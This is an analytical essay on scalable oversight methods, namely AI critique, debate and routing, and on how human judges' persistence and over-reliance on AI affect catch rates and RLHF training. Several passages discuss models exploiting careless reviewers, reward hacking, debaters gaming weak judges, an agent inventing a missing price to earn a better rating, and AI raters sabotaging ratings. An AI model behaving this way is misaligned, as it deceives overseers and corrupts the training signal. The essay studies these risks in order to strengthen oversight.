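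A company that wanted to prove its oversight was effective could collect results from planted errors, which would be much stronger evidence. Article 14 doesn't require this and sets no minimum catch rate. Planted errors also work only where people agree on what counts as an error. If an AI shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, careful reviewers could still disagree about whether there is anything to correct.

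## AI help for human judges in scalable oversight

In scalable oversight, a person's verdict may help train the next model as well as decide what happens to the work under review, so a missed error can affect that model's future work. The main methods include critique, debate and routing, and each relies on the person's persistence in a different way.

### What the person has to do

In AI critique, one model writes an answer and a second model lists its faults. A person reads both, works out which criticisms are correct, adds any faults missing from the list, and rates the answer. The method assumes that people will check each criticism and keep looking for faults after they reach the end of the list.

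That second assumption looks doubtful. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more faults in a model's answers when they could see AI critiques. Most of the faults they listed came directly from the model, and these alone were about as many as unaided people found, so they must have added fewer of their own than unaided people did. This resembles effort crowd-out, although the critiques may have already included some faults that people would have found themselves.

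People can still contribute by checking the problems an AI critic lists. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), AI critics caught substantially more planted bugs than people paid to review code. People who worked with a critic wrote thorough reviews with fewer trivial or imaginary problems than the critics produced alone. Rejecting a false criticism takes some effort, but probably less than searching for a fault that nobody has mentioned.

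Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims over several turns, and a person picks the winner. They hoped that any argument for a false answer would contain at least one false step and that the opposing AI would point it out, so the person would have to judge only that step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge would need to read in an ideal case. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. If the computation has m steps, each combining two inputs, the judge needs at most

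log₂(m) + 3 bits

For a computation with a million steps, the judge would read about 23 bits. About 20 of these identify the disputed step, and the other three are the step's two inputs and its output.

In theory, debate requires very little persistence from the judge. But the proof assumes that the debaters never miss a winning move, that every dispute comes down to a step the judge can check, and that the judge checks it correctly. A dispute about whether a plan is safe may instead branch into several others, and a judge who stops halfway can only choose the side that sounds better.

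Routing worked best in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The AI's rating is final when its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the remaining cases, with or without AI help. This assumes that the AI's confidence helps predict where it is wrong, and that people will keep working carefully through a queue of only difficult cases.

### How debate has worked with human judges

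*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results on debate as mixed. In a 2022 study, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in that situation. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges and found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

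Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with human judges on little-known scientific and technical topics. People chose between two statements, read a debate with three turns from each debater, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

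This is encouraging, but the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be a return to the average. They finished only about nine points ahead of the people with a single adviser. With roughly 90 and 80 people in the groups, that difference could also be chance.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether people would follow a longer dispute to its end, because each person judged only one debate and the researchers limited each turn to 100 words to keep people's attention. Reading a whole debate doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, made 369 people go through every turn of a debate in order, and rhetorical tricks such as added jargon still shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

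In practice, judges usually know which answer the AI prefers and expect it to be right. To study this situation, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each and a chatbot, and told them it was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on three of the four questions. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer.

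Half of these people first read the AI's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate. This made no clear difference overall, but in an unplanned analysis, this group did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong.

The conversations suggest that persistence can help people get past an AI's mistakes. In 72 of them, people ended with the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions by asking in different ways, or pieced the answer together from what they learned. In another 20, the chatbot simply gave the right answer this time. But more work doesn't always help. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online, and people became more confident even in the wrong ones.

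### Ten ways to check the same sentences

The most detailed study of routing comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence. They used the majority verdict as the AI's rating and the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence.

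The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the average unaided person on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide those 280 raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. When those people could see the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, it rose to 91.3%.

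To find out which kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how accurate individuals were on the 280 routed sentences. The researchers don't report the 45% directly, but it follows from their figures.

| What people saw | All routed sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
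|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped them more when the AI was right, but led them to over-rely on it when it was wrong.

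"Debate" here meant showing people two complete fact-checks, one for each verdict. It neither helped nor hurt significantly. The AI had not been trained to argue for both sides, and the text was twice as long as the next longest kind of help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have disengaged and ignored the fact-checks. If so, debate didn't help because people lacked the persistence it depends on, but the experiment can't show whether they stopped reading or read everything and remained undecided.

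None of these experiments measured persistence. People could skip a sentence, but the researchers asked them to avoid it and published no skip rates. Every kind of help increased the average time per sentence, which doesn't suggest that people rushed to accept the AI's answer. But the help also gave them more to read, so the extra time doesn't show that they searched harder for errors.

In one test, some people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working without AI help, those offered this bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those who weren't, though the difference was barely significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, so low motivation seems unlikely to be the main reason they followed the AI.

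### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment with the same pool of people, many of whom had become more experienced. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%.

| Who decides the routed sentences | Accuracy on all sentences, earlier | Accuracy on all sentences, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
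| Unaided people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the routed sentences, showing people everything, including verdicts and the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Apparently, help that suits beginners can hinder people who have learned the job.

Some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may also reflect practice, because many of the people who produced the higher figure had taken part before, while the lower figure came from the first round. The comparison of ten groups is fairer because they worked during the same period, and there the benefit of evidence was significant (p = 0.023). But the researchers tested nine kinds of help, which makes it more likely that one would look useful by chance.

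The gains from routing have also been hard to reproduce on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that routing raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was much more accurate than the people on average. On the datasets that involved spotting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and human persistence can't help much when people are sent the wrong cases.

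Xu and colleagues also tried splitting cases into smaller questions and asking people the ones the AI was unsure about, but this did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced questions about the gardening advice. A conscientious person could answer them all without considering whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

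### Why people's judgements need to be independent

A human check is useful only to the extent that people notice errors the AI doesn't. If an AI errs on 10% of items and people catch 70% of those errors, 3% of items are still wrong afterwards:

0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03

If seeing the AI's answer cuts the catch rate to 50%, 5% remain wrong. (Both figures ignore right answers that people wrongly override.)

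People's overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm, as it did with Shaw and Nave's chatbot.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 3,957 items from tasks such as detecting deception and judging whether a planned action is safe. The researchers took the most common answer from three people on each item. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the item into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers.

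| Panels of three people | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy, smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of items. Sonnet and the unaided panels were both wrong on about 22% of all items, so no method of choosing between their answers could have fixed those. When the panels had Sonnet's help, both were wrong on nearly 28%.

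The experiment has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed. They also judged each model by the answer it gave on its own, which was not always the one it suggested to people. The differences are large, though, and appeared with both kinds of help.

People saw the possible answers in random order and without the model's confidence, so deference to the AI's top answer can't fully explain the results for Sonnet. When the top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list rarely chose the right one (only 11% of the time on one set of deception tasks). The wrong answer may have come with a better-sounding reason, or it may have been the one people would have chosen anyway.

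Unaided panels recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for panels that saw Sonnet's answers and 84.9% for those with Gemini's smaller questions. The help made people better at recognising safe plans, but approving an unsafe plan is usually the more serious mistake in oversight.

### How missed errors get into training

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. If a person approves the faulty booking code, that approval helps train the reward model to predict high ratings for similar code.

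A single missed error does little damage. If people reject 70% of the answers that contain a certain fault and approve the answers without it, the reward model can still learn that the fault is bad. If they reject only half, the signal is weaker but still counts against the fault. A fault that people hardly ever notice is a more serious problem.

Suppose 100 answers each contain one error, obvious in 50 and hidden in the other 50. If people catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, they approve five answers with obvious errors and 45 with hidden ones. Training on these ratings strongly discourages obvious errors but barely discourages hidden ones. It may even encourage hidden errors that make an answer look better. For instance, an agent that invents a missing ticket price may get a higher rating than one that admits it couldn't find the price.

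Persistence affects which errors are hidden from a reviewer. Someone who always stops after four minutes will miss a fault that takes eight minutes to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* notes more generally that a model may learn to exploit careless checking by producing answers that look good but contain systematic flaws. Shi and colleagues add that if AI help leads people to repeat the model's errors, training may reward unsafe behaviour despite human review.

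The argument is plausible, but the human-judge experiments described here did not train a model on people's ratings, so they can't show how much a given loss of persistence would change a model's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the method of judging matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training through debate with an AI judge reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings by exploiting flaws in how its work is judged. But Carro and colleagues cite another study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge.

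### When people see only hard cases

Routing could help or harm people's persistence. It removes the long run of correct answers that makes people complacent. But it also removes the easy cases that give them a rest and a sense of progress, leaving the work that demands the most patience.

The stopping model shows how these effects could cancel out. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 12% of all sentences and 40% of the routed ones. The table combines these error rates with the values from the earlier worked example, assuming that errors in routed cases take twice as long to find and that people know this.

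| Queue | Stops after | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4.8 minutes | 61% |
| Routed cases only | 17.9 minutes | 83% |
| Routed cases only, each minute feels twice as costly | 9.8 minutes | 62.5% |

People in the model catch a larger share of the errors in routed cases, but only if they are willing to spend almost four times as long on a case before giving up. If working through hard cases back to back makes each minute of checking feel twice as burdensome, nearly all the improvement disappears.

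Routing also doesn't prevent over-reliance. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts on the routed sentences followed the AI too often, even when they also saw that its confidence was low. Removing the easy cases may reduce the complacency that comes from the AI's good track record, but a persuasive explanation can still mislead people on a single case.

Routing only the AI's uncertain cases to people also keeps some errors from them. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it was confident about. People could check a random sample of confident cases, or cases with seeded errors, to measure what gets missed. This would also give them some easier work, although too much of it might bring the complacency back.

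Nobody appears to have tested how routing affects persistence. An experiment could give two groups the same hard cases, mix easy cases into one group's queue, and let everyone stop work on a case whenever they liked. Comparing how many errors each group caught in the hard cases, and how long they worked before stopping, would show whether the easy cases help people keep going or lead them to give up sooner.

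### Whether better AI raters make persistence matter less

If AI raters become accurate enough, people giving up early may not matter much. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after reading debates about COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that giving people the final say over a leading 2026 model would make fact-checking less accurate.

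In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's judgements but often failed to improve those of AI models, which had much less room to improve. When not instructed to hold a false belief, the leading companies' models were right at least 79% of the time after the debate, compared with 58% for people. The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the human judges, but it still gives no reason to prefer them on accuracy.

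One reason to keep people in oversight is that they make different mistakes from models. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of people and models overlapped less than those of Sonnet and Gemini (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60). Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test items by choosing between a person and a model, and on 75% by choosing between the two models. This advantage is modest, and no method they tried reliably achieved it. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best version of routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources.

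Jain and colleagues give other reasons that don't depend on average accuracy. People have to say what they want in new situations, because an AI can't simply work out human values that are still changing. A model might also learn to sabotage the ratings it gives, so people need a way to check it that doesn't rely on its honesty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for reducing the risks of advanced AI, says that people are generally much slower than automated monitors at detecting misuse. But they may be harder to exploit, because some prompts can get past the safeguards of many AI models.

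The argument about sabotage is the hardest to answer with accuracy figures. An AI rater could do better than people on every benchmark and still approve one dangerous kind of output, especially if it shares a weakness with the model it is rating. This argument supports independent human checks, and a person who adopts the AI rater's verdict after a quick look isn't checking independently. Keeping people in the process for this reason makes sense only if they are willing and able to disagree with the AI.

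Even if accuracy is the only concern, better AI raters may not remove the need for human persistence, because the models they supervise are improving too. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods in 2025 and found that debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

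People will probably do less routine rating, so their patience will matter less there. They may still write the rules that AI raters follow, provide training examples, and test whether the raters work. People doing that job would examine far fewer cases, but if they gave up too early on one, they could leave a flaw in an AI rater that judges millions of answers.
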